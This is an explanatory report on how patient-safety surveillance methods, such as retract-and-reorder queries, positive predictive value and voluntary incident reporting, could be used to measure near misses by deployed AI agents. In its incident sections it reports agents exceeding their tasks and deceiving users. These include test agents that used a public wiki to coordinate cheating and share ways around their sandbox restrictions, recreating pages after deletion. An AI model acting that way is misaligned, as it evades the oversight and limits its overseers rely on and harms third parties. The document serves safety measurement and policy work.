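# Measuring near misses in deployed AI agents with methods from patient safety surveillance

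## Errors, near misses and harm: what is being counted

Patient safety surveillance means finding and counting mistakes in hospital treatment, including the many that harm nobody. Over the past two decades, researchers have developed ways to find these mistakes in records that hospitals already keep. AI agents, which run code, send messages and change files on people's behalf, also leave records. Whether the hospital methods work for agents depends first on which events we want to count.

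A doctor on a busy ward might have the wrong chart open and order a blood thinner for the wrong patient. Two minutes later she notices the name on the screen, cancels the order and enters it again for the right patient. No nurse has acted on the first order, and nobody files a report. Similarly, a programmer might ask an AI agent to clear out some old test files, only for the agent to choose the wrong directory. The programmer happens to be watching, reads the command and stops the agent before it deletes anything. He then rewords the request and continues working.

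Both cases are invented but plausible. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case from the company's internal incident log. When a user said "cancel my job", the agent searched a computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, even though it could have been a colleague's.

### Errors with and without harm

An error is an action that was not what the person or the rules called for, or the omission of a necessary step, whether or not harm followed. An adverse event is harm to a patient caused by care rather than by the illness, and it can happen without an error. AHRQ PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, gives the example of a patient who had a stroke during an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. The doctors had good reason to do the examination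 and did it in the standard way. For agents, the matching term is realised harm, such as lost data or a leaked password.

A near miss is an error that could have caused harm but did not. In the primer's example, a nurse hands a man's pills to the other patient in a shared room, who sees that they are not his and says so. A more confused patient might have swallowed them. The primer attributes near misses to either early detection or luck, and the two kinds are worth naming separately. An intercepted error is one that someone or something caught in time, while a harmless uncaught error is one that nothing caught but that, by luck, did no harm. The glossary of the Betsy Lehman Center, a patient-safety agency in Massachusetts, gives an example of each: a nurse happens to realise that a physician wrote an order in the wrong chart, and a patient with a penicillin allergy receives penicillin and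 has no reaction.

*Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care* (Cooper, Williams and colleagues, 2018) presents a harm scale for family practice that makes this distinction. Its "no harm" category includes a patient who took an immune-suppressing drug for months without the routine blood tests. A separate category includes a prescription for two tablets a day instead of one, which was corrected by a pharmacist who knew the patient.

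Definitions differ on whether a near miss can reach the patient. The US military health system's *Patient Safety Event (PS Event)* (Health.mil, 2023) reserves "near miss" for events that never reached the patient, and calls those that reached the patient without harm "no-harm events". *Updating Eindhoven* (Woodier, Burnett and Sampson, 2024) found no clear agreement on what a near miss is among health professionals, regulators and people from other safety-minded industries. *Defining near misses* (Kessels-Habraken, Van der Schaaf and colleagues, 2010) analysed how staff in two Dutch hospitals handled 143 errors. The errors that stopped short of the patient differed significantly from those that got through, whether or not the latter did any harm, because someone had detected them and responded effectively. Counting both kinds of harmless event only as "near misses" hides that difference,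 which is a reason to keep separate names for them within that category.

Whether an error was intercepted or went through without causing harm also affects which methods can detect it. A retract-and-reorder query, which looks for hospital orders cancelled and re-entered for another patient, finds only intercepted errors. It would miss the penicillin that did no damage, because that order was never cancelled. A reviewer who reads the whole chart might find it, provided the chart mentions the allergy. Similarly, if the programmer had looked away and the wrong directory had held only stale copies, he might never have learned that the agent had deleted it. Only someone reading the agent's record afterwards could have found the deletion.

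"Precursor" is a broader term for an event or condition that tends to come before a serious incident and can be counted earlier. The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004) treats near misses as the immediate precursors of possible later adverse events and estimates that they are 7 to 100 times as frequent, which is much of their appeal when data are scarce. But a precursor need not be an error. An agent's standing permission to delete a company's live database is a precursor even before the agent has done anything wrong. The OECD's term "AI hazard" has a similar meaning. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes the OECD's definition of a hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, where "incident" requires harm. Whether near misses have the same causes as harm is disputed.

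### Agents and the places where people watch them

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or filling in forms. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses nearly the same definition. The agent works in a loop. The model reads the request and writes a tool call, which is an instruction to a program, such as to list files or send an email. The surrounding software carries out the call and returns the result, which the model reads before choosing the next step. A transcript is the stored record of what the agent read, wrote and did in one run. The fullest transcripts contain the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, every tool call with its result, and the model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought. Ezell and colleagues point out that public incident databases usually lack this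 material because companies contribute voluntarily and transcripts may be sensitive.

Who can read the transcripts depends on where the agent is running, and the published evidence comes from three quite different places.

In customer deployment, outside users use an agent for their own purposes. The tasks vary and the consequences are real, but the developer's view of what the agent does can be limited. Anthropic can follow whole sessions of Claude Code, its own coding agent. When customers build their own agents on Anthropic's programming interface (API), the company sees individual tool calls but cannot reliably group them into sessions.

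Internal use is the work a developer's own staff give to agents. The developer can review the session and ask the employee what they meant, which helps greatly in deciding whether an action was an error. The "cancel my job" case comes from this setting. But people who build AI models are unusual users, so an error rate measured on them may not hold for an accounts department.

Pre-release testing runs an agent on tasks designed by the developer or an outside evaluator, often in a mock environment and often to provoke mistakes. These tests can produce many errors that are easy to study, but how often errors occur depends on which tasks the designers chose. A deletion inside a sealed test machine is also not quite a near miss, because it could not have hurt anyone. Data from deployment can include tests too. Some of the riskiest-looking tool calls in Anthropic's customer traffic were attempts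 to smuggle out data, and the company believes many of these were security tests but could not confirm this from the logs.

### Why a count is not a rate

Forty agent errors in a month may be many or few, depending on the number of opportunities for error. Dividing the count by that number, the denominator, gives a rate. Columbia University's *Our Impact* shows how much the choice of denominator matters. In one large medical centre, automated detection found more than 5,000 wrong-patient orders in a year. That was only 58 per 100,000 orders, but one in six clinicians placed an order on the wrong patient, and one inpatient in 37 had an order meant for somebody else. A later trial, which Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Do Electronic Health Records Cause Patient Mixups?* describes, found about 90 errors per 100,000 order sessions. One session can contain several orders, so the higher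 figure is not evidence that care declined.

An agent's error rate also depends on what the errors are divided by, and the possible rates differ more than in medicine. Suppose 10,000 sessions contain 100 errors and each session makes 50 tool calls. The rate is then one error per 100 sessions, or one per 5,000 tool calls. For wrong deletions, the number of deletions would be a better divisor than either, because most tool calls delete nothing.

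Even a sound denominator does not rescue a count that missed most of the errors. What ends up in a register is roughly a product:

recorded errors = opportunities × error rate × share noticed × share of those recorded

If an agent makes errors in 1% of 10,000 sessions, and people notice half of those errors and record a tenth of the ones they notice, the register contains five errors. If the company then adds a convenient "report a problem" button and the recorded share doubles, the register contains ten, even though the agent's error rate hasn't changed.

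Public evidence on when people notice agent errors is limited and skewed. Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, reconstructed 30 episodes from public complaints about three coding agents. In none did the person notice the problem before the action began. Nine noticed during the action, five after it but before further effects, and 16 only once damage had occurred. Yan warns that these counts are not rates. The zero is especially hard to interpret, because a user who stops a bad command before it runs has little reason to complain publicly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines reports of agents damaging files, gives more encouraging results. Where the report showed whether the user was aware of the harm, 83% noticed immediately, 10% noticed later, and 8% remained unaware. The 8% figure is almost certainly too low for agent use in general, since unnoticed errors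 are seldom reported.

Public registers record errors mainly when they cause harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 publicly disclosed events, of which 92 were safety failures with no attacker involved. In 87 of those 92, someone suffered a real consequence. This does not mean that 95% of agents' unprovoked errors do damage, because near misses of this kind did not reach the public record. Kumar and colleagues state that their catalogue cannot supply failure rates.

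### What a flag is worth

Automated methods avoid the problem of reluctance to report by searching the records directly, but some of their flags are wrong. A monitor, for example, is an automated system (often a language model) that reads transcripts and flags suspect ones. It might read 10,000 sessions, of which 100 contain an error.

| | Error | No error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 5 | 25 |
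| Not flagged | 80 | 9,895 | 9,975 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged events that are real errors, here 20 of 25, or 80%. Sensitivity is the share of all real errors that the method flags, here 20 of 100, or 20%. Specificity is the share of error-free cases that the method leaves unflagged, here 9,895 of 9,900, or 99.95%. A manager who checks only the flagged events will find that four in five are real errors and may well be satisfied with the monitor, even though it missed 80 of the 100 errors.

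Studies tend to publish PPV because it is easier to measure than sensitivity. To measure PPV, reviewers need only look at the 25 flagged sessions. To measure sensitivity, they must find the errors among the 9,975 unflagged sessions, and a random sample of 500 of those would contain about four. For example, *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) reports a PPV of 76.2% for the wrong-patient version of retract-and-reorder and adds that it does not detect other types of error. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) develops such measures and acknowledges that they do not capture the errors that reach patients and cause harm.

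PPV also depends on how common errors are. If only 10 of the 10,000 sessions contained an error, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the monitor would flag two real errors and about five false ones, and its PPV would drop from 80% to under 30%. A PPV measured in pre-release tests that provoke errors on purpose will therefore overstate the monitor's PPV in ordinary customer sessions.

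All of these figures depend on someone being able to tell which sessions belong in the "error" column, which is less certain than the table makes it look. AHRQ PSNet notes that even highly trained reviewers usually reach only moderate agreement on whether an adverse event occurred.

### Why the hospital comparison tempts, and where it strains

Hospitals turned to automated measurement because relying on staff reports had failed. AHRQ's *Automated Retract-and-Reorder Measures to Improve Medication Safety* quotes Jason Adelman, the physician who developed the wrong-patient measure, as saying that staff at NewYork-Presbyterian used to report about six wrong-patient orders a year, while the automated search found 10,000 in a year. Six events a year are too few to show whether a new safeguard works, but 10,000 are enough. Staff may have left out errors that had been corrected, without meaning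 to hide them. In *Fix and forget or fix and report*, a study based on interviews with front-line staff, one interviewee explains that when a physician writes in the wrong chart, nurses call to have the order moved to the right one, and do not think of it as a near miss if they had the chance to fix it.

Agent developers seem even better placed, because a full transcript records each step and often the reasoning before it, while a hospital's order log shows only that someone clicked. But not every record is this complete, as the unlinked API calls show, and a transcript may not reveal what the user really wanted. Agents' speed is a bigger problem. The doctor had two minutes to spot the wrong name before anyone acted on the order, but an agent's delete command can finish before its user has read it, which leaves fewer interceptions to count. Agents also can't be relied on to retract their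 own mistakes as clinicians do. In the file-damage reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known, though reports of damage leave out agents that caught their mistakes in time.

Many agents are copies of one model, so a fault can recur wherever the same circumstances do, across thousands of users on the same afternoon. The trial with 90 errors per 100,000 sessions involved 3,356 clinicians, each with different habits, and one clinician's slip is weak evidence about the next clinician. A single well-understood near miss is therefore more informative for agents than it would be in a hospital. Sharing a model also means that errors arrive in clusters, so 10,000 sessions may provide far less evidence than 10,000 independent ones would, and that a rate measured in one month may describe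 a model that customers have stopped using by the next.

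## Voluntary reports: what hospitals and AI companies choose to disclose

Other hospitals, like NewYork-Presbyterian, receive few reports of wrong-patient orders from their staff. In an interview with Columbia University Irving Medical Center, Jason Adelman cites a study in which the average hospital received nine such reports in a year, whereas his automated search found more than 5,000 errors in one large centre. The comparison is rough because a large centre handles more orders than an average hospital, and because the two methods catch partly different events, since staff may report an order that nobody cancelled. But even if the large centre placed twenty times as many orders as the average hospital, staff reporting at the average rate would have filed only 180 reports.

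Staff reports also miss much of the harm that patients suffer. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services asked hospitals whether they held incident reports on specific events in which care had harmed patients. Doctors had identified these events by reading the records of a national sample of Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Staff had reported 14% of the events. Hospital administrators said staff had not seen another 62% as something to report. The remaining quarter were of a kind that staff usually report but had not reported in this case.

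The Inspector General's most recent study, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), looked at patients from October 2018. It found that hospitals had missed about half of the harm events, often because staff did not regard the event as harm or did not normally record events of that kind. The increase in the captured share from 14% to about half may be real progress, but the samples differ, and a hospital that widens its definition of harm will capture more even if its staff are no more forthcoming. Neither figure covers near misses. Hospitals probably capture a smaller share of those, because there is no injured patient to prompt a report.

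### Why errors go unreported

Staff cannot report errors they did not notice, so harmless uncaught errors are almost absent from their reports. Asking more people helps a little. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a review of reporting in nine safety-critical American industries, cites an emergency-room study in which clinicians identified most of the new incidents, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers identified others.

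Fear of blame can keep people from reporting errors they did notice. Wei and Heim describe fear of being identified, and of the reprisals or damaged reputation that could follow, as a primary reason individuals stay silent. The fear persists even when reports are anonymous. It can change the mix of reports as well as their number, because people may report a faulty pump but not their own error.

Reporting also takes time. A clinician may need ten seconds to correct an order and ten minutes to fill in a form about it, and that time is hardest to spare on the busiest shifts. Adelman suspects that busy conditions also lead to more wrong-patient orders. In his trial, clinicians in hospital wards and emergency departments made more of these errors than clinicians in outpatient practices did. If he is right, reports will be scarcest where errors are most common.

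Some staff also doubt that an event counts as reportable, like the nurses who saw nothing to report once they had moved an order to the right chart. The 62% in the Inspector General's first study suggests that many staff take the same view even when a patient is hurt.

Professions also differ in how much they report. Nurses filed most of the reports that the Inspector General traced in 2012, and Wei and Heim find that in several industries one group of people submits most of the reports. Nurses' reports will tend to describe drug administration better than diagnosis, and a ward where doctors never report may look safer than it is.

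### When a rise in reports is good news

A separate count of errors can show whether a rise in reports comes from more errors or from more reporting. Suppose an automated search finds 200 wrong-patient orders at a hospital in each of two years. Between those years, the hospital promises not to punish staff who report mistakes, and reports of such orders rise from 4 to 20. The reports alone would suggest that errors had increased fivefold, but the search count is unchanged, which shows that staff have become more willing to report errors.

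Without a second count, the mix of harmless and serious events is a weaker clue to why reports have increased. Deaths and serious injuries are hard to leave out, so if reports of harmless events increase while reports of serious ones stay level, better reporting is the more likely explanation. One hospital study that Wei and Heim cite found that 82% of reported incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. If a hospital receives no reports of harmless errors, its staff are probably not reporting them.

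The number of voluntary reports depends heavily on participation, as aviation and the railways show. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the US aviation regulator, has received more than two million reports since 1975. American railways have a similar scheme for close calls, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined it, according to Wei and Heim. The lack of reports from the other companies does not mean that they have no close calls. Kumar and colleagues note NASA's warning that its aviation reports cannot establish how often events occur or whether they are becoming more common.

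### How the public collections of agent incidents were made

Public records of agent failures also depend on decisions to disclose, made by companies, customers and security researchers instead of nurses. For the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, academic demonstrations and court records. They found 602 candidates, merged 115 duplicates and kept 487 records, each with a retrievable source and a supporting quotation.

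In 336 of these records a generative AI system took the action, and in 81 of the 336 (24%) a real party suffered harm. Kumar and colleagues reject the conclusion that about a quarter of agent failures hurt someone, and their breakdown by type of disclosure shows why. Ninety-four of the records describe attacks on systems in use or failures with no attacker, and 78 of those (83%) involved harm. The other 242 describe weaknesses that researchers reported to a vendor or demonstrated themselves, and only three of those involved harm. Because the 24% combines both groups, another hundred published demonstrations without harm would have lowered it to 19% without any change in how agents behave. A single security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, and leaving those out raises the overall share to 31%.

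The same blending could mislead anyone who compares kinds of agent. Harm appears in 8% of the records on agents that ask for approval before acting and in 54% of those on fully autonomous agents. But only two of the 25 records on approval-seeking agents come from attacks or failures in the field. The rest are researchers' findings, which rarely involve harm for any kind of agent. The registry also does little to separate errors that a safeguard intercepted from errors that were harmless by luck, because the sources for 390 of the 487 records do not establish what any safeguard did. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how they collect and classify such events.

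METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a smaller and more selective list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR grades each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stayed within the bounds of the task, and the highest covers agents that resisted an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down. Of the 44 cases, 25 involved some overreach and some deception, and in five the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

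METR drew these cases from three sources. It took 18 from its own capability tests, choosing the most interesting after a quick look through more than 100 successful attempts to cheat. Another 24 came from public documents, mostly describing what METR believes was real use, and companies shared the last two anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents developers publish about new models. Anthropic's disclosures therefore make up nearly half the list, while a company that publishes nothing would not appear among the public cases, however badly its agents behaved.

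METR reports that in none of the 44 cases on the list did an agent effectively disable a monitor or erase evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them. But a case in which an agent did erase the evidence would have been much less likely to get onto the list, and METR cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

A third collection, *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), examines how failures came to light in 36 incidents drawn from court documents, regulatory filings, company accounts, academic papers and the press. In 19 of them (53%), no monitoring alert had gone off, and people discovered the failure through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. Most of the incidents did not involve agents. They include a lawyer's filing with invented citations and the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which dates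 from 1999. Bajaj labelled the incidents herself. A second engineer checked 20 of them and agreed with her on the type of failure in every case, but the study gives no such check on whether an alert had gone off.

Five of the 19 silent failures are faults in the measuring system itself, which Bajaj counts as silent by definition. Without that category, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. This still can't be used to estimate how often monitoring misses a failure. Failures that an alert stopped early seldom end up in court, which raises the share, and undiscovered failures are missing altogether, which lowers it.

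### The wiki incident

In 2026 a very large incident stayed out of all these public records for months. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. AI agents began editing it on 24 May. OpenAI was testing them on timed tasks that involved looking things up on the web, and they used the wiki to share answers, links and ways around the restrictions on their test machines. A moderator noticed in June and started deleting pages, and backup pages appeared in response. Visitors from OpenAI's own network first arrived on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day.

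The public learned of this only in early September, from Reuters and from a report by outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective. The researchers could count the posts without OpenAI's help because the wiki keeps an edit history. They used it to rebuild the deleted pages and found roughly 17,000 posts on DseWiki, under more than 3,700 names, and about 18,000 across all the sites they had identified.

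The count grew as more people searched. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding more sites within days. Fortune (2026) reported nearly 30 edits on a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites. The 18,000 figure is best treated as a minimum. It also has no denominator, because outsiders do not know how many test runs produced the posts or how many other runs posted nothing.

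The incident began in testing, but it affected a real wiki, where a moderator had to clean up after agents that should not have been there. It therefore counts as minor realised harm rather than a near miss. It might have led to more serious harm, because some of the posts shared methods for escaping the test environment.

Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI explained its silence. The company said it had historically treated misalignment, an AI system's failure to follow human intentions, as a research question to write up in publications such as system cards. It considered the wiki incident "similar to the ones we'd shared" and said AI developers had no clear standard for reporting such events. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, unnamed employees told Reuters that executives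 had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

OpenAI's own account resembles the nurses' doubt about whether a corrected order counts, and the employees' account resembles the fear of blame in hospitals. The published evidence does not show which mattered more. However, a single decision at OpenAI kept thousands of agent posts out of public view, far more than the one error that goes unrecorded when a nurse says nothing.

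After the story broke, some registers counted it more than once. The OECD's monitor uses AI to help turn news stories into incident entries. One entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), places the start of the episode in May 2023. A second from the same day, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), places it in spring 2024. Two days later, a third, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combined the episode with the July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by other OpenAI agents. The AI Incident Database's page on *DSEWiki* has a single entry with the right date. Yearly counts therefore differ between registers, even for an event this well known.

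OpenAI has since changed its practice. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for tracking, investigating and disclosing such behaviour, along with six reports covering the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. If OpenAI publishes more incidents in 2027, the count alone will not be enough to tell whether its agents have become worse or the framework is working.

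### What the law leaves out

Laws can require companies to report events they could otherwise keep private, but each requirement has a threshold that determines which events are reported. Three sets of rules matter most for the large developers.

| Rules | What developers must report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury following loss of control of a model or tampering with its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases in which a model deceives its developer to defeat controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services |
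| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | "Critical safety incidents", a term that California also uses | 72 hours | State authorities |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Serious incidents, such as disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, deaths, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | EU AI Office and national authorities |

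Deception is the only one of California's reporting triggers that does not require anyone to be hurt. It applies only when the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Most of the errors that matter for measurement fall far below that threshold, including the agent's attempt to delete a colleague's job on Anthropic's cluster and a wrong deletion that a programmer stopped in time.

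Even serious events can fall outside reporting rules. California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover the wiki incident either. In Europe, a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not fit neatly into any of the code's categories, according to TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI did send the European Commission a report on the incident, though the Commission would not say when it arrived. Such reports go to regulators and not to the public, so outside researchers may know nothing about an incident that a company has reported.

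With a threshold based on harm, whether an error is recorded also depends on luck. Two copies of the same agent might make the same error and each delete a directory, one containing outdated files and the other a hospital's only copy of its patient records. Only the second deletion could become reportable. This threshold excludes the harmless cases, which are far more numerous and could reveal the fault before it causes harm.

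The duties also fall mainly on the developers of the largest models, who may not be the first to hear of a problem. In a European poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who reported trouble with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. Users of an agent will probably complain to the company whose application they were using. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, add that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often cannot observe incidents. They recommend that reporting cover the whole supply chain.

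### Should companies have to report near misses?

GovAI's brief lists reporting near misses first among its seven recommendations, and also recommends reporting incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. One reason to include near misses is that they are common. Wei and Heim cite an estimate of up to 300 for each harmful event, which is higher than the Institute of Medicine's estimate. People can also discuss near misses more frankly because there is no victim and no lawsuit.

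The first problem is volume. Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions a day, and in 0.5% of them a user stops a mistaken action. If every near miss needed its own report, the company would file 5,000 a day, most of them trivial, and the few important ones would be easy to overlook. Wei and Heim warn about this volume of reports. Under a workable rule, companies might file individual reports only where the possible harm was grave or the failure was new, and give totals for the rest.

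That lets companies dispute which failures are grave, and companies have used such leeway before. When American car makers had to hand over documents about safety defects under unclear rules, some denied that the problems were safety-related, and one later issued a recall for the same problems. Where state data breach laws exempted encrypted data, companies did not report thefts in which the thief had also taken the key. In the states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%.

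Regulators want reports partly so that they can hold companies to account, but a company that expects a fine has reason to look less carefully for problems. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act already gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting. Aviation addressed this conflict by sending reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines, removing names and, with some exceptions, keeping the reports out of enforcement. GovAI proposes to pilot a similar "safe harbor" for early and candid reports from AI developers. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model will transfer easily. AI companies compete over the details that a useful report would contain, and they lack the labour unions that help run some of aviation's other reporting schemes.

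A legal duty to report near misses is probably worth the burden for a narrow class of events, such as agents that get out of a test environment or defeat a monitor. The case is weaker for everyday slips, because developers can search their own logs for those, and having to report each one might discourage them from searching.

### What reports are still good for

Voluntary reports are poor evidence of how often something happens, but a single good report can explain why it happened. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an agent incident into three groups: how developers built the system, the circumstances in which it ran, and the agent's own mistakes in observing, understanding or deciding. In one of their examples, an agent with remote access to a user's computer made unrequested changes and left the computer unusable. The access was part of the circumstances, and the decision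 to go beyond the request was the agent's mistake. Limiting the access would prevent damage even if nobody could stop the agent from making the mistake. Investigators could not identify that remedy from a log search that counts broken machines, but they could from a report that includes enough of the agent's activity log.

Reports also reveal failures that nobody thought to look for. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a test suite of 1,054 cases in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Because all of these cases involve an attacker, the suite doesn't show how agents fail without one, as happened in 92 of the registry's failures. The wiki incident exposed a gap in monitoring. A monitor that reads one transcript at a time might detect a single odd edit to a website, but only someone who examined thousands of edits together could see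 that agents were helping one another to cheat.

Reports can also describe how severe an incident was, which a count cannot. METR's grades distinguish an agent that exceeded its task from one that also took steps to hide it. That distinction matters more to a company deciding whether to withdraw a model than whether the model had 40 incidents or 50. A few well-described cases can also show what an automated search should look for. Adelman could count wrong-patient orders by the thousand after specifying the trace that a corrected one leaves in the order log.

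## Retract-and-reorder: finding wrong-patient orders in hospital logs

A corrected wrong-patient order leaves three entries in the log. A clinician places an order for one patient, cancels it within 10 minutes, and places the same order for a different patient within the next 10 minutes. Researchers call this sequence a retract-and-reorder (RAR) event, and a database query can find every instance in a year of hospital orders. The National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 2723* calculates a rate by dividing the number of RAR events by the number of electronic orders placed in the same period. The Forum, which endorses measures of American health care quality, first endorsed this one in 2015.

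### Why the sequence points to an error

Suppose a doctor orders potassium for Mr Adams at 9:00, cancels it at 9:02 and orders potassium for Mrs Brown at 9:03. She is much more likely to have had the wrong chart open than to have changed her mind about Mr Adams and then happened to decide that Mrs Brown needed the same drug. No single step would justify that conclusion, because doctors cancel orders for many good reasons and may order potassium for several patients in a morning. But Mr Adams's condition had little time to change in two minutes, and the second order suggests that she meant the first one for Mrs Brown.

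The rule requires the same clinician to take all three steps, since a second doctor who cancels an order may simply disagree with it. Researchers also remove some sequences that have an innocent explanation. Spector and colleagues exclude orders that a computer generated and orders that clinicians place in batches, such as flu vaccines for a high-risk group. Lambert (2022), in *Preventing Wrong-Drug and Wrong-Patient Errors with Indication Alerts in CPOE Systems*, describes a further exclusion. If anyone orders the cancelled item again for the first patient within 24 hours, the event doesn't count, because that patient probably needed it after all. (CPOE, or computerized provider order entry, is the software in which clinicians place orders.)

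The idea that a quick cancellation signals a mistake predates the wrong-patient measure. In 2008, Ross Koppel and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published a study of 114 drug orders that 75 physicians at an urban hospital had placed and stopped within two hours. According to AHRQ's *Identifying drug orders stopped within 45 minutes of prescribing can help detect medication errors*, the researchers interviewed the physicians, and a pharmacist or physician separately reviewed each order. They judged two-thirds of the orders stopped within 45 minutes to be inappropriate, for example because the drug or dose was wrong, compared with 55% of all the orders stopped within two hours. The sample was small, and Garrod and colleagues report an interval of 53% to 77% for the two-thirds figure.

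Koppel's search could find orders that were probably wrong, but someone had to ask the physician what the error was. The re-entered order provides much of that information automatically. In Spector and colleagues' model, the cancelled order is the error, the new order is the correction, and the difference between them identifies the type of error. If the patient changed, the clinician had probably ordered for the wrong patient, and if only the dose changed, the dose was probably wrong.

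### Checking the flags by telephone

Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, tested how often flagged orders had been placed for the wrong patient. Between May and August 2010, they telephoned clinicians soon after the query flagged one of their orders and asked what had happened. Of 223 flagged events, 170 were wrong-patient orders, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 76.2% (95% confidence interval 70.6% to 81.9%).

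The researchers then ran the query on all the orders that clinicians had placed in four hospitals during 2009. The query found 6,885 events, according to Adelman, in *Diagnostic Error Measures*, a set of lecture slides. About a quarter of these would have been false alarms, so the estimated number of real errors is smaller:

6,885 events × 0.762 = 5,246 wrong-patient orders

That is about 14 a day. Multiplying the ends of the confidence interval in the same way gives a range of roughly 4,860 to 5,640. The range accounts for random variation in which 223 events were chosen, but it depends on flags from the summer of 2010 being as reliable as those from 2009.

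The slides also mention calls to 236 clinicians, 13 more than the number of events in the published calculation. Perhaps some clinicians did not answer or declined to talk. Even if all 13 missing events had been false alarms, the PPV would have been 72%, so the gap barely weakens the result.

The correction for false alarms matters when comparing published rates. Columbia University reports 58 wrong-patient orders per 100,000, which corresponds to the estimate of 5,246 errors. The uncorrected 6,885 events would give about 76 per 100,000. Many later studies report uncorrected events, so a reader who compares their rates with the figure of 58 could mistake the effect of the correction for a difference in safety.

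Most of the errors would probably have done little damage, but Lambert notes that Adelman and colleagues rated 166 of them as life-threatening, 359 as serious and 1,274 as clinically significant. Clinicians had cancelled these orders, so the ratings describe potential harm.

### How the researchers decide what was an error

Spector and colleagues published a detailed guide to the method in September 2026. Every 30 minutes, a program copies the latest orders and cancellations into a separate database and searches them for new events. It then creates a short questionnaire prefilled with the details of each event and emails the research team a link. A researcher phones the clinician as soon as possible, and always within six hours of the event, while the clinician can still remember it. To limit disturbance, the team does not call anyone who gave or declined an interview in the previous three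 months.

The interviewer asks the clinician open questions about what happened, why it happened and what could have prevented it, without asking them to confess to an error. Two other clinicians then read the answers and the order details, and each independently decides whether the event was the type of error the query was designed to find. A third settles disagreements. Reviewers who are unsure must count the event as a false alarm, and this rule is more likely to make the published PPVs too low than too high.

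A false alarm can occur when a clinician cancels a duplicate order and then happens to place the same order for another patient. The cancelled order was a mistake, but it was for the right patient. Garrod and colleagues also mention specialists who go from patient to patient ordering intravenous feeding. These specialists place and cancel many similar orders in quick succession, which the query can easily flag as wrong-patient errors.

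The interviews also have weaknesses. *Develop and Validate Health IT Safety Measures to Capture Violations*, Adelman's final report on a project that ended in 2022, states that the researchers called whichever clinicians were convenient to reach, during office hours from Monday to Friday. Nobody checked whether flags are as reliable at night as during the day. Some clinicians may have been reluctant to admit a mistake, which would make the true PPV higher than the measured one.

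### Wrong doses, wrong frequencies and other variants

The same design can find many errors unrelated to the patient's identity. Spector and colleagues examined 21.4 million orders that clinicians in one large health system placed in 2018. Clinicians cancelled 385,965 of them (1.8%) within 30 minutes. Drug orders made up a quarter of all orders but two-thirds of these cancellations.

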